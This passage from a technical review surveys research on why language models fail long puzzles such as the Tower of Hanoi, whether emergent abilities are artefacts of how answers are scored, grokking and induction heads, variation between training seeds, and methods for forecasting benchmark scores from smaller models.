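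*BeyondBench* (2025) describes one such failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model answering without a long chain of thought, made 22 correct moves in the seven-disk puzzle and then tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3. In the shortest solution, the smallest disk moves on every odd-numbered turn, so move 23 should have moved disk 1. The model's output continued for another 40 moves and ended at move 63 with a claim that the puzzle was solved, though any solution needs at least 127 moves.

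The model had lost track of where the disks were. The answer format in Apple's study may have encouraged the same mistake, because it lists each move but not the resulting position. A model that doesn't also write down the position has to reconstruct it from all the earlier moves, and transformers are bad at this kind of tracking in a single pass. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examines the Tower of Hanoi and river crossing puzzles, also found that models had particular trouble when they had to produce the full solution all at once.

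### Letting the models write a program

According to *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, models allowed to answer with a program solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high accuracy. They could evidently produce the algorithm but couldn't carry it out step by step for hundreds of moves.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that this misses the purpose of the test. A teacher who sets an integration problem already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can work it out, which a student who uses software hasn't shown. The algorithms for these puzzles are also probably in the training data. Finally, they doubt that a model can be expected to write complex code if it can't follow a sequence of steps reliably. Later coding results count against this last argument. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, rose from 60 per cent to nearly 100 per cent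 in one year, according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*.

The table shows how Apple's main findings held up when someone changed the test.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing Tower of Hanoi cases above 12 disks | The collapse at seven or eight disks remained |
| Removing river crossings with six or more pairs | The failures from three pairs up remained |
| Making DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token | It collapsed at eight disks instead of nine |
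| Putting the algorithm in the prompt | The models collapsed at about the same point |
| Asking for a program | The models solved 15 disks |

It is less clear why the models' chains of thought got shorter on hard puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues attribute this to a built-in limit on how much the models can reason, while the *Comment* suggests that the models were adjusting to the output limit. That explanation is plausible for the 12-disk Tower of Hanoi but hardly for a river crossing of 11 moves. The drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that it depends more on how each company trained its model than on the transformer design they share. Shojaee's team could use most of the closed models only through their public interfaces, so it couldn't look inside them for the cause.

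### Claims of a plateau in 2024 and 2025

When Apple's study appeared, many people already suspected that progress was slowing. In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Sutskever's talk about the end of pretraining followed in December. When OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, many users thought the improvement was too small for such an expensive model.

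OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-4.5 show why opinions differed. The model solved 37 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, about four times as many as GPT-4o, the general-purpose model it was meant to improve on. But o3-mini, a far cheaper model trained to reason, solved 87 per cent. Larger-scale pretraining had clearly helped, and RL had helped much more for the money. The results gave companies a good reason to change how they used their compute, but were poor evidence that AI as a whole had stopped improving, or even that pretraining had. Raschka has since argued from loss data that pretraining has not stopped improving.

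### What the AI100 report says about scaling

The most prominent recent statement of this view comes from AI100, a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the state of AI every five years. The third report appeared in November 2026. Michael Wooldridge chaired its 12-person panel, which included other well-known AI researchers such as Peter Norvig. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, reports that the panel gave two reasons: developers are running short of new, high-quality data, and the compute for leading models costs too much.

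These claims concern supply and price, like the ones Epoch AI tried to measure, and neither is a test result showing that larger models stopped improving. The panel expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning, and it doesn't predict that progress will stop. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the study's 12 main conclusions. The last is that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented and that, if that pace continues, the next five should be just as surprising.

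The panel also has reason to be careful about predicting dates. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) describes a talk about the report in which Wooldridge discussed why experts in 2021 had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go. Stanford's annual AI Index concluded in April 2026 that AI capability was accelerating and had not reached a plateau. The two reports are compatible, since models can improve quickly while one way of improving them gets more expensive.

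### A proof with millions of lines

Mathematical proofs are another test of long reasoning, because one false step makes a proof invalid. In July 2024, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProof, which combines a language model with the RL method behind AlphaZero, had solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary language, without a proof checker, which was a gold-medal score.

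If each step of a 1,000-step proof had a 1 per cent chance of containing an uncorrected error, the chance of getting every step right would be about 1 in 23,000. AlphaProof did not need near-perfect accuracy because Lean rejects faulty steps, so the system could try again before building on them. The models in Apple's study had no such checker, and a mistake at move 40 spoiled everything after it. The 2025 results are better evidence about models working alone, since those models had to find their own mistakes.

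Neither result is a good guide to how reliably a model does ordinary tasks, which are often less clearly defined than a mathematical problem. τ-bench tests whether a model can hold a conversation with a simulated customer while using tools and following a company's rules. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports that no model in the 2026 AI Index scored above 71 per cent on it. At that rate, a model would handle three such tasks in a row correctly only about 36 per cent of the time. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) contrasts the Olympiad gold medals with the much simpler task of reading analogue clocks, which the best model did correctly 50.1 per cent of the time and people did correctly 90.1 per cent of the time. These figures are from the spring, and newer models may do better.

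### Telling a limit of the method from a limit of the test

A sensible approach is to change one thing at a time and see whether the failure persists. The researcher should check that every case has a solution and that the answer fits within the permitted length, then try other prompts and answer formats, and let the model use the tools it would have in practice. If the failure disappears after one of these changes, the test caused it. Extra training is also worth trying, since it overcame most of the failures on Liu and Lee's videos of moving cups.

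If the failure persists after all this, the next step is to repeat the test on later models built the same way. Results should be measured in moves rather than disks, because a model that goes from eight disks to ten has quadrupled the length of the solution it can carry out. If the failure point stays the same over several generations while scores on other tasks rise, that is good evidence of a limit of the method.

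By this rule, Apple's firmest result is that the models' performance collapsed at about eight disks when the prompt included the algorithm. This establishes a limit on the reasoning models of early 2025 when they worked without tools. Showing that the method itself has this limit would take results from several later generations, so a test can confirm such a ceiling only after developers have tried for some time to overcome it.

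## The view that new abilities appear suddenly, and the reply that the measure creates the jump

On some tests, models scored no better than guessing over several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then scores rose steeply. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent. If such abilities are common, a developer could train a model ten times larger than the last one and find that it can do something the smaller models showed no sign of. The main reply is that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers, and that the models themselves improve steadily.

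### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that the loss of large models is predictable but their specific abilities are not. They compared loss, which is an average, to a season's average weather, which is easier to forecast than the weather on a single day.

Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example is three-digit addition in GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right, the 13-billion version got 8 per cent, and the 175-billion version got 80 per cent. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30 per cent, and the 280-billion version scored 60 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues worried that harmful abilities could arrive in the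 same way, while the predictability of the loss encouraged companies to keep building larger models.

Wei, Tay and colleagues gave the usual definition of an emergent ability in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022): one that larger models have and smaller ones don't. They collected dozens of cases and concluded that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. One was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, even at 175 billion parameters and about 3 × 10²³ operations. Its developers suggested that the design might be at fault and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

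Wei and colleagues allowed that the same ability can appear at different scales in different models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance where GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA had not, perhaps because of better data. The training method can also change the scale. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to add four- and five-digit numbers, but in models trained to write out their intermediate steps, doing so began to help with eight-digit addition at only 40 million parameters.

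### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, offered a different explanation. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters, N. The chance of getting the whole answer right then follows in three steps, where c and α are constants, α is negative, and the answer has L tokens:

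- loss per token = (N/c)^α
- chance that one token is right = e^(−loss)
- chance that all L tokens are right ≈ (chance that one token is right)^L

The last step assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. This isn't strictly true, but the resulting curves look much like the published ones.

Small error rates compound over the tokens of an answer, as they did over the moves in Apple's puzzles. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.90 gets a whole 20-token answer right about 12 per cent of the time (0.90²⁰), and one with an accuracy of 0.99 gets it right about 82 per cent of the time.

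| Per-token accuracy | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The middle and last columns describe the same model outputs, but the middle column improves steadily from the first row, while the last column stays near zero and then rises sharply.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. At a per-token accuracy of 0.70, the model gets about one answer in 1,250 right, so a test with 100 questions will most likely give a score of zero and make a rare ability look absent. Gaps between model sizes also make a curve look sharper. OpenAI offered GPT-3 in four sizes, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so a chart can't show whether the score rose suddenly or gradually between those two sizes.

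Multiple-choice tests create jumps in another way. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.31, it scores zero on that question. A shift of 0.02 from the wrong option to the right one earns full marks. When many questions are this close, a slight improvement in the probabilities can raise the total score a lot.

### Changing the measure

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted an answer as correct only if all of it was right, accuracy on the longer problems showed the familiar jump. They then scored the same outputs by edit distance, which is the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. When the researchers scored whole answers again on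 many more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly in line with the formula.

Next they surveyed the abilities that others had reported as emergent on BIG-Bench. If the models caused the jumps, the jumps should appear under most reasonable measures. But the jumps on a hand-made list of emergent abilities involved only 4 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred measures, and two of these accounted for more than 92 per cent of the cases. Those two were exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which uses the probabilities the model gave to the options, its jumps also disappeared.

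A jump could also appear in BIG-Bench by chance, because its 220 tasks, about 40 measures and about 10 model families give nearly 90,000 combinations to search.

Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to emerge suddenly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

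These results show that the choice of measure alone can create a jump, but not that it created every jump. The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford HAI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". His tests support this claim much better for the arithmetic tasks than for abilities in general, partly because several of the models, such as PaLM and Gopher, were private.

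### Why a smoother measure is not yet a forecast

Users often need the whole answer to be correct. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. For these tasks exact match is the measure that matters, and a rise from 12 to 82 per cent turns a useless tool into a fairly useful one, even if nothing abrupt happened inside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best measure depends on what people want.

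Changing the measure also doesn't flatten every curve. If GPT-3 got each digit of a three-digit sum right or wrong independently, its scores would imply a per-digit accuracy below 0.22 for models under 6 billion parameters, 0.43 at 13 billion and 0.93 at 175 billion. This curve is much gentler than the original, but it still rises fast, with accuracy doubling between 6 and 13 billion parameters.

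A harder problem for forecasters is that researchers usually find the smooth measure after they have seen the jump. Wei and colleagues had already considered the objection that the measure creates the jump. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved with scale even among small models whose scores were near chance, but they couldn't use this to calculate the scale at which the scores would rise sharply. Long answers also magnify small mistakes in a forecast. If a forecaster expects a per-token accuracy of 0.97 and the model reaches 0.99, the predicted chance of getting a 20-token answer entirely right is 54 per cent, while the actual chance is 82 per cent.

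*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a test of the objection. A researcher would fit a smooth measure, such as the probability of the correct answer, using only models below the scale of the jump, then predict the scale at which the all-or-nothing score will rise. An accurate prediction would support the view that the measure creates the jump. If the smooth measure itself changed abruptly, that would be evidence of a real discontinuity.

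The mix of questions and the prompt need checking as well as the measure. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that combining easy and hard questions in one score can hide smoother progress within each group, and that the prompt can matter as much as the model. A model may fail with bare instructions and succeed after a few worked examples, so a claim that it lacks an ability should hold in both cases.

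### Abilities plotted against loss

Model size is a poor horizontal axis for these charts because a smaller model trained on more text can outperform a larger one, as Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. Du, Zeng and colleagues therefore plotted scores against pretraining loss in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests.

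On each test, models of different sizes with the same loss had nearly the same score. On eight tests, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and in Chinese. These tests differ a good deal in content and format, but on all four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb.

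Du and colleagues also checked whether the measure caused the threshold. On the two examinations, they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the probability the model assigned to the correct option. This probability also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues argue that some of the smooth curves used as evidence against sudden jumps are misleading. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. With four options that are equally often correct, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average score of 1.5, and one that gives every option 0.25 has a score of 0.75. Neither has learned anything about the questions. A model can therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 just by becoming less overconfident, and only a score below 0.75 shows that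 it can tell right options from wrong ones. Du and colleagues suspect that only the largest LaMDA beat guessing on the four tasks where Schaeffer's team made LaMDA's jumps disappear. This objection is plausible but not settled, because they had to infer how Schaeffer's team had scaled the scores.

The threshold in these results is a bend in the curve, after which scores climbed gradually. A forecaster who knew where the bend was could use a scaling law to estimate when a model would reach it. For example, if an ability began at a loss of 2.2 on Chinchilla's text, the original Chinchilla formula says a model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 billion parameters to reach it. If the ability began at 2.1, the model would need about 2.9 billion. But a researcher can locate the bend only after some model has passed it, and the 2.2 doesn't carry over to models with other data or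 tokens. Du and colleagues also note that nothing guarantees further thresholds at larger scales.

### Grokking

Some of the best evidence for abrupt change comes from following a single network through training. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on tasks such as modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. If the clock has 113 numbers, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37, and there are 12,769 possible sums. Researchers train the network on some of the sums and test it on the rest.

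A network can quickly memorise its training examples and still perform at chance on other examples. Training would ordinarily stop there, but Power and colleagues found that a network trained for much longer could go from chance to perfect accuracy on sums it had never seen. They called this grokking. It took longer when the network had fewer training examples.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and adds numbers by adding angles, so that 150/113 of a turn ends at the same place as 37/113. This let them measure how much of the method was present at each point in training. The network first memorised the examples, then gradually built the general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally removed those answers. Test accuracy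 rose suddenly after the general method had been developing for some time.

This supports the idea that abrupt results have gradual causes. It is less useful for forecasting, because Nanda and colleagues could define their measure only after reverse-engineering a network that had already learned the task.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the delay. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) also finds three stages, and attributes the change to weight decay, a standard setting that keeps pulling parameters towards zero, which removes stray components and leaves the clean method. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares the network to a ball stuck in a shallow dip, which random jolts eventually knock into a deeper one. The jolts come from training on small random batches. On this theory, the logarithm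 of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate, so doubling the batch size roughly squares the wait. Anyone with a small network can test this prediction, although the theory comes from a much simplified model. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) examines whether grokking is a true phase transition, like water freezing, and mentions a rival view that it's closer to the slow settling of glass.

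### Induction heads

Abrupt learning also occurs in models trained on ordinary text. A transformer divides its attention among units called heads, and an induction head continues repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and later reaches "Ms" again, the induction head finds the earlier "Ms" and raises the probability of "Okafor".

Copying with an induction head takes two steps in different layers, so a transformer with one layer can't do it. First, a previous-token head adds a record of the preceding token to each token's list of numbers. The induction head can then find a token whose predecessor matches the current token, and copy that token.

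*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that induction heads form within a short window of training, and that models become much better at using earlier text at about the same time. The change is large enough to cause a visible bump in the otherwise smooth loss curve. One-layer models have no such bump. The paper adds that most abilities people care about, such as arithmetic, would affect the loss far too little to be visible on that curve.

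In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for abrupt changes on single tasks in Pythia, a set of public models with saved copies from throughout training. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability it gave to the correct next number stayed very low for most of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Because a probability has no cutoff, the scoring can't have produced this jump.

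The researchers then took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the copy just after the jump and imposed them on the copy just before it. The earlier copy could then do most of the task, so it had lacked little besides the right attention patterns. In a separate experiment on artificial data, directing the heads to the right parts of the input from the start made learning smooth and almost immediate.

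*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) similarly reports abrupt changes at the same point in training in several continuous measures of a small model, including the vocabulary it used. Together these results rule out the strongest version of the measurement view, that all jumps come from scoring. But they concern small models and simple skills, and a sharp change during one training run doesn't imply a sharp change from one model size to the next.

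### Runs that differ only by chance

Every training run starts from random parameters and processes its text in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Large runs are too expensive to repeat, so scaling charts usually show one run for each model size and can't show how much of a jump is due to the choice of seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that had failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew.

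A gradual change in the chance of success can look like a jump even with a perfect measure. Suppose failed runs score 0 and successful ones score 90. If the chance of success rises from 40 to 60 per cent between two sizes, the average score rises from 36 to 54, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 90. A developer who trains one model of each size might first see a score of 90 at either size, or at neither.

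The split between successful and failed runs remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on loss. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers, or with only one attention head per layer. Above those limits, a group of successful runs appeared quite suddenly, but at sizes well below those at which most runs succeeded. A chart with one run per size would therefore tend to overstate how large a model has to be to succeed.

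For a test closer to real use, the researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of language models from Alibaba, randomised the last layer, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10 per cent of the mix, some of the 80 runs of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero and the rest reached 25 per cent or more. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better. The runs near zero had failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the result is better evidence about learning a format than about knowledge. The ordinary training loss showed no such split, so a developer watching only the loss couldn't have told a successful run from a failed one.

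Baherwani and colleagues found the same kind of chance variation in Pythia, using models trained from ten random seeds at each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Some of the small models never learned the number sequence. At 160 million parameters and above, all ten models of each size learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Nobody has repeated this comparison with the largest models.

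### Forecasting a change from inside the model

If an ability depends on parts that form one after another, the first part can give warning of the rest. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this with induction heads by training 30 two-layer transformers, differing only by seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The models learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. In every run the previous-token head formed first, typically 975 steps before copying, and the order in which it formed across runs almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned to copy (a rank correlation of 0.977). The training loss ranked the runs equally well, but typically only 50 steps ahead, when the change was already under way.

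Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to new runs. Its 300-step forecast windows contained the step at which copying appeared in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. The fixed delay did not hold when he changed how he trained the models. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay, and so did halving the batch size. A proportional rule worked better. Copying appeared after about 1.19 times as many steps as the previous-token head had taken to form, so if the head formed at step 5,000, copying would follow at about step 5,950.

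He also looked for false alarms, which most studies of warning signs don't do. He trained models on a language where attending to the previous token was useful on its own, and prevented them from learning to copy in ten runs. The head still formed in all ten, and the simple rule wrongly predicted copying every time. The false alarms disappeared when the rule also required an early sign of copying. But these models were tiny, and researchers had understood the parts of this ability for years, whereas nobody knows which parts to watch for most of the abilities that matter in a leading model.

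### The remaining dispute about prediction

The critics have shown that a steep curve under exact-match or multiple-choice scoring isn't evidence of a sudden change in the model. Anyone who claims such a change now has to show it under a continuous measure, with enough questions and preferably several seeds. Proponents of abrupt change have done this for some skills in small models. They haven't shown that large models gain important new abilities at sharp thresholds of scale, and Zhao's results suggest that even when each run changes sharply, the trend across many runs can be gradual.

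The two sides still disagree about whether a forecaster can predict the scale at which an ability will appear when every existing model seems to lack it. On Schaeffer's account this should often be possible, because small models already succeed very occasionally and a large enough test will detect those successes. Du's account is that models whose loss is above the threshold are only guessing on some tasks, so their scores show no trend to extrapolate. OpenAI avoided this difficulty in its GPT-4 forecast by leaving out the programming problems that its small models never solved. To settle the dispute, a developer would have to publish a forecast for problems like those before training the larger model.

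## Whether a model's scores can be predicted from smaller models

A developer planning an expensive training run wants to know what the finished model will score on tests of mathematics, coding or hacking. The cheapest evidence comes from models that already exist. Since 2024, researchers have proposed several ways to extrapolate from those models, and many report errors of only a few percentage points. The errors are hard to compare because some studies forecast a model with a thousand times the compute, while others forecast the rest of a run already under way. Nearly all the studies also tested their forecasts on models that had already been trained.

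### From compute to loss to score

The usual method has two steps. The forecaster fits a scaling law to small models to estimate the loss of a larger one, then converts that loss into a score. The second step uses an S-shaped curve, because scores start near the level of guessing, climb, and level off near a maximum. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* gives the curve as:

score = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

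L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, a is the most that a model can gain over guessing, L₀ is the loss at which a model has made half of that gain, and k sets the steepness of the curve. The value of k is negative because scores rise as loss falls.

The loss can be averaged over general text or measured on the test itself. Meta used the loss on the correct answers to forecast Llama 3's scores on multiple-choice tests, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025).

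In an invented example, guessing gives 25 per cent, the best possible score is 90 per cent, L₀ is 1.0 and k is −10. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by a tenth.

| Training compute, in operations | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1.40 | 26% |
| 10²¹ | 1.26 | 29% |
| 10²² | 1.13 | 38% |
| 10²³ | 1.02 | 54% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.92 | 70% |

A straight line through the first three models' scores would predict about 50 per cent at 10²⁴ operations, 20 points too low. The S-curve gives the correct score, but only if the developer knows its parameters. These are hard to estimate from the early models because the first two score so close to guessing that very different curves would fit them equally well.

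Errors in the two steps also compound. If the developer forecast a loss of 0.97 for the largest model instead of 0.92, the predicted score would be 62 per cent instead of 70.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* measured the error of the second step alone by giving the S-curves the true loss at each later point in training. The curves' predictions of scores on 66 tests were still off by an average of 3.56 points, so even a perfect forecast of loss can lead to a poor forecast of a score. The error was about four times as large for unfamiliar model families as for repeat runs of familiar models.

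### Why the wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice tests are easy to grade but surprisingly hard to forecast. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which the regular trend in loss disappears. They used five families of models and twelve tests, and followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score:

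1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write.
2. Convert this to a share of the total probability that the model gives to the listed options.
3. Mark the question as correct if the correct option has the largest share.

On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the first quantity rose reliably with compute, and its correlation with compute was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. After the second step, the correlation was that high for only about 40 per cent of questions, and the third step reduced the correlations further.

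The later steps also depend on the probabilities the model gives the wrong options, so a forecaster who predicts the correct option's probability exactly may still not know the score. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option.

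These effects don't cancel out over many questions. Moving probability from one wrong option to another changes the score only if one of them is close to becoming more probable than the correct option, so the average amount of probability on wrong options is a poor predictor of accuracy. The Brier score, a smoother measure, has the same weakness because it also depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options.

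Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability that a model assigns to each wrong option on each question. They found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, which gives some hope for this approach. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They left open whether anyone could extrapolate such noisy trends.

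### A direct law and the evidence against it

Krajewski and colleagues leave out the loss and predict scores from compute. They first rescale each multiple-choice score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1, then fit a power law to its negative logarithm:

−ln(score) = A / C^α

C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each test. For example, if a model scores 0.40 and α is 0.2, a model with ten times the compute should score 0.56, and one with a hundred times the compute, 0.69. The formula can produce an S-shaped curve with only two constants to fit.

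Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters on two different datasets. Their main experiment used a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, with 20 tokens per parameter in every run. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The error averaged 2.0 points over twelve tests, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible curve with a bend in it had a slightly larger average error, 2.5 points. The team also reports that its law extrapolated better than the two-step method on the same runs.

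Lourie and colleagues found scores much less predictable in their 2025 reanalysis, where only 18 of 46 tests followed a linear law. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped abruptly, or showed too much noise or too little trend to support a prediction.

Lourie and colleagues also found that a trend can depend on details of the experiment. Two research groups had trained models on some of the same text collections and given them ten of the same tests. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a consistent trend in one group's results but rose and fell in the other's, where the questions had fewer answer options. The text used to measure loss also mattered. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, models trained on two different collections followed the same curve on a test of common sense. When they measured it on computer code, one collection appeared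 much better than the other, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

The two studies measured different things. For its main test, Krajewski's team kept the data and training method fixed, predicted scores from compute, and measured how far off the forecasts were. When fitting the law, it also excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing. Lourie's team used a broader set of tests, predicted scores from loss on a chosen text, and counted how often the relationship was close to a straight line after a simple transformation. A smooth S-curve can fail that standard, so 18 out of 46 is not the success rate of forecasts in general. The 2-point error that Krajewski's team found is little evidence of how accurate forecasts would be if a developer changed the data or picked an unusual test.

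### Using models from many developers

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead uses 77 public base models from 21 families. It collects their scores on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so a few numbers can summarise most of its results.

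Ruan and colleagues found those numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture as much of the difference between models as possible. The first combination, a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80 per cent. Adding a second that emphasised mathematics and coding and a third that mainly reflected programming raised the total to about 97 per cent.

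Within each model family, general ability rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute, but some families got more ability than others from the same compute. Test scores from different families therefore don't follow a single curve when plotted against compute. Plotting them against general ability instead lets researchers use models from every family to fit a single S-curve for a new test.

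The researchers fitted such curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, whose training took 8.4 × 10²² operations, and used them to predict the scores of 30 larger models. They included tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. For the arithmetic, they lowered the compute cutoff. Scores on these tasks followed smooth curves, and the forecasts were much more accurate than those based on compute alone. The method also predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks from weaker models' results.

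Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and in September checked them against 20 models released in the meantime, so nobody could have adjusted the formulas to suit these models. Such tests are rare in this field. The forecasts matched the new models' scores well, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with about 430 times as much compute as Llama 2 7B.

But the forecasts used the new models' own scores on the standard tests, which developers can measure only after training, so they showed that scores on some tests predict scores on others. To forecast the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet, a developer would first have to estimate its general ability from its planned compute, and the September check didn't measure the error in that estimate.

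Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, also pooled public models, but included thousands that developers had trained further after pretraining. They estimated roughly the best score to expect from a given amount of pretraining compute by fitting an S-curve for each test that 98 per cent of the models should fall below. At 10²⁴ operations, the curve gave a score of 83 per cent on a test of following instructions and 54 per cent on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

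Zhang and colleagues fitted each curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. A curve meant to have 98 per cent of models below it would have an error of 3 points if 95 per cent of the newer models fell below it. The average error was 2.2 points, a fairly small improvement on the 3.6 points for a flat line that ignored compute. They checked only amounts of compute that both periods covered, so they tested whether the curves still applied to newer models, but not whether they extend to larger ones.

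The curves were stable on four of the six tests and shifted most in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters could score about 3 per cent on the hardest MATH problems at the start of their data and about 94 per cent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the estimate rose from 15 to 52 per cent. A forecast for the hardest MATH problems based on the early relationship between size and score would have been about 90 percentage points too low, because developers found much better ways to train models of the same size.

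### Forecasting the rest of a training run

Once a training run has started, its early results can improve the forecast. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* describes a small neural network trained to do this, using 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. The network predicts a model's later test scores from its scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in a sample of text.

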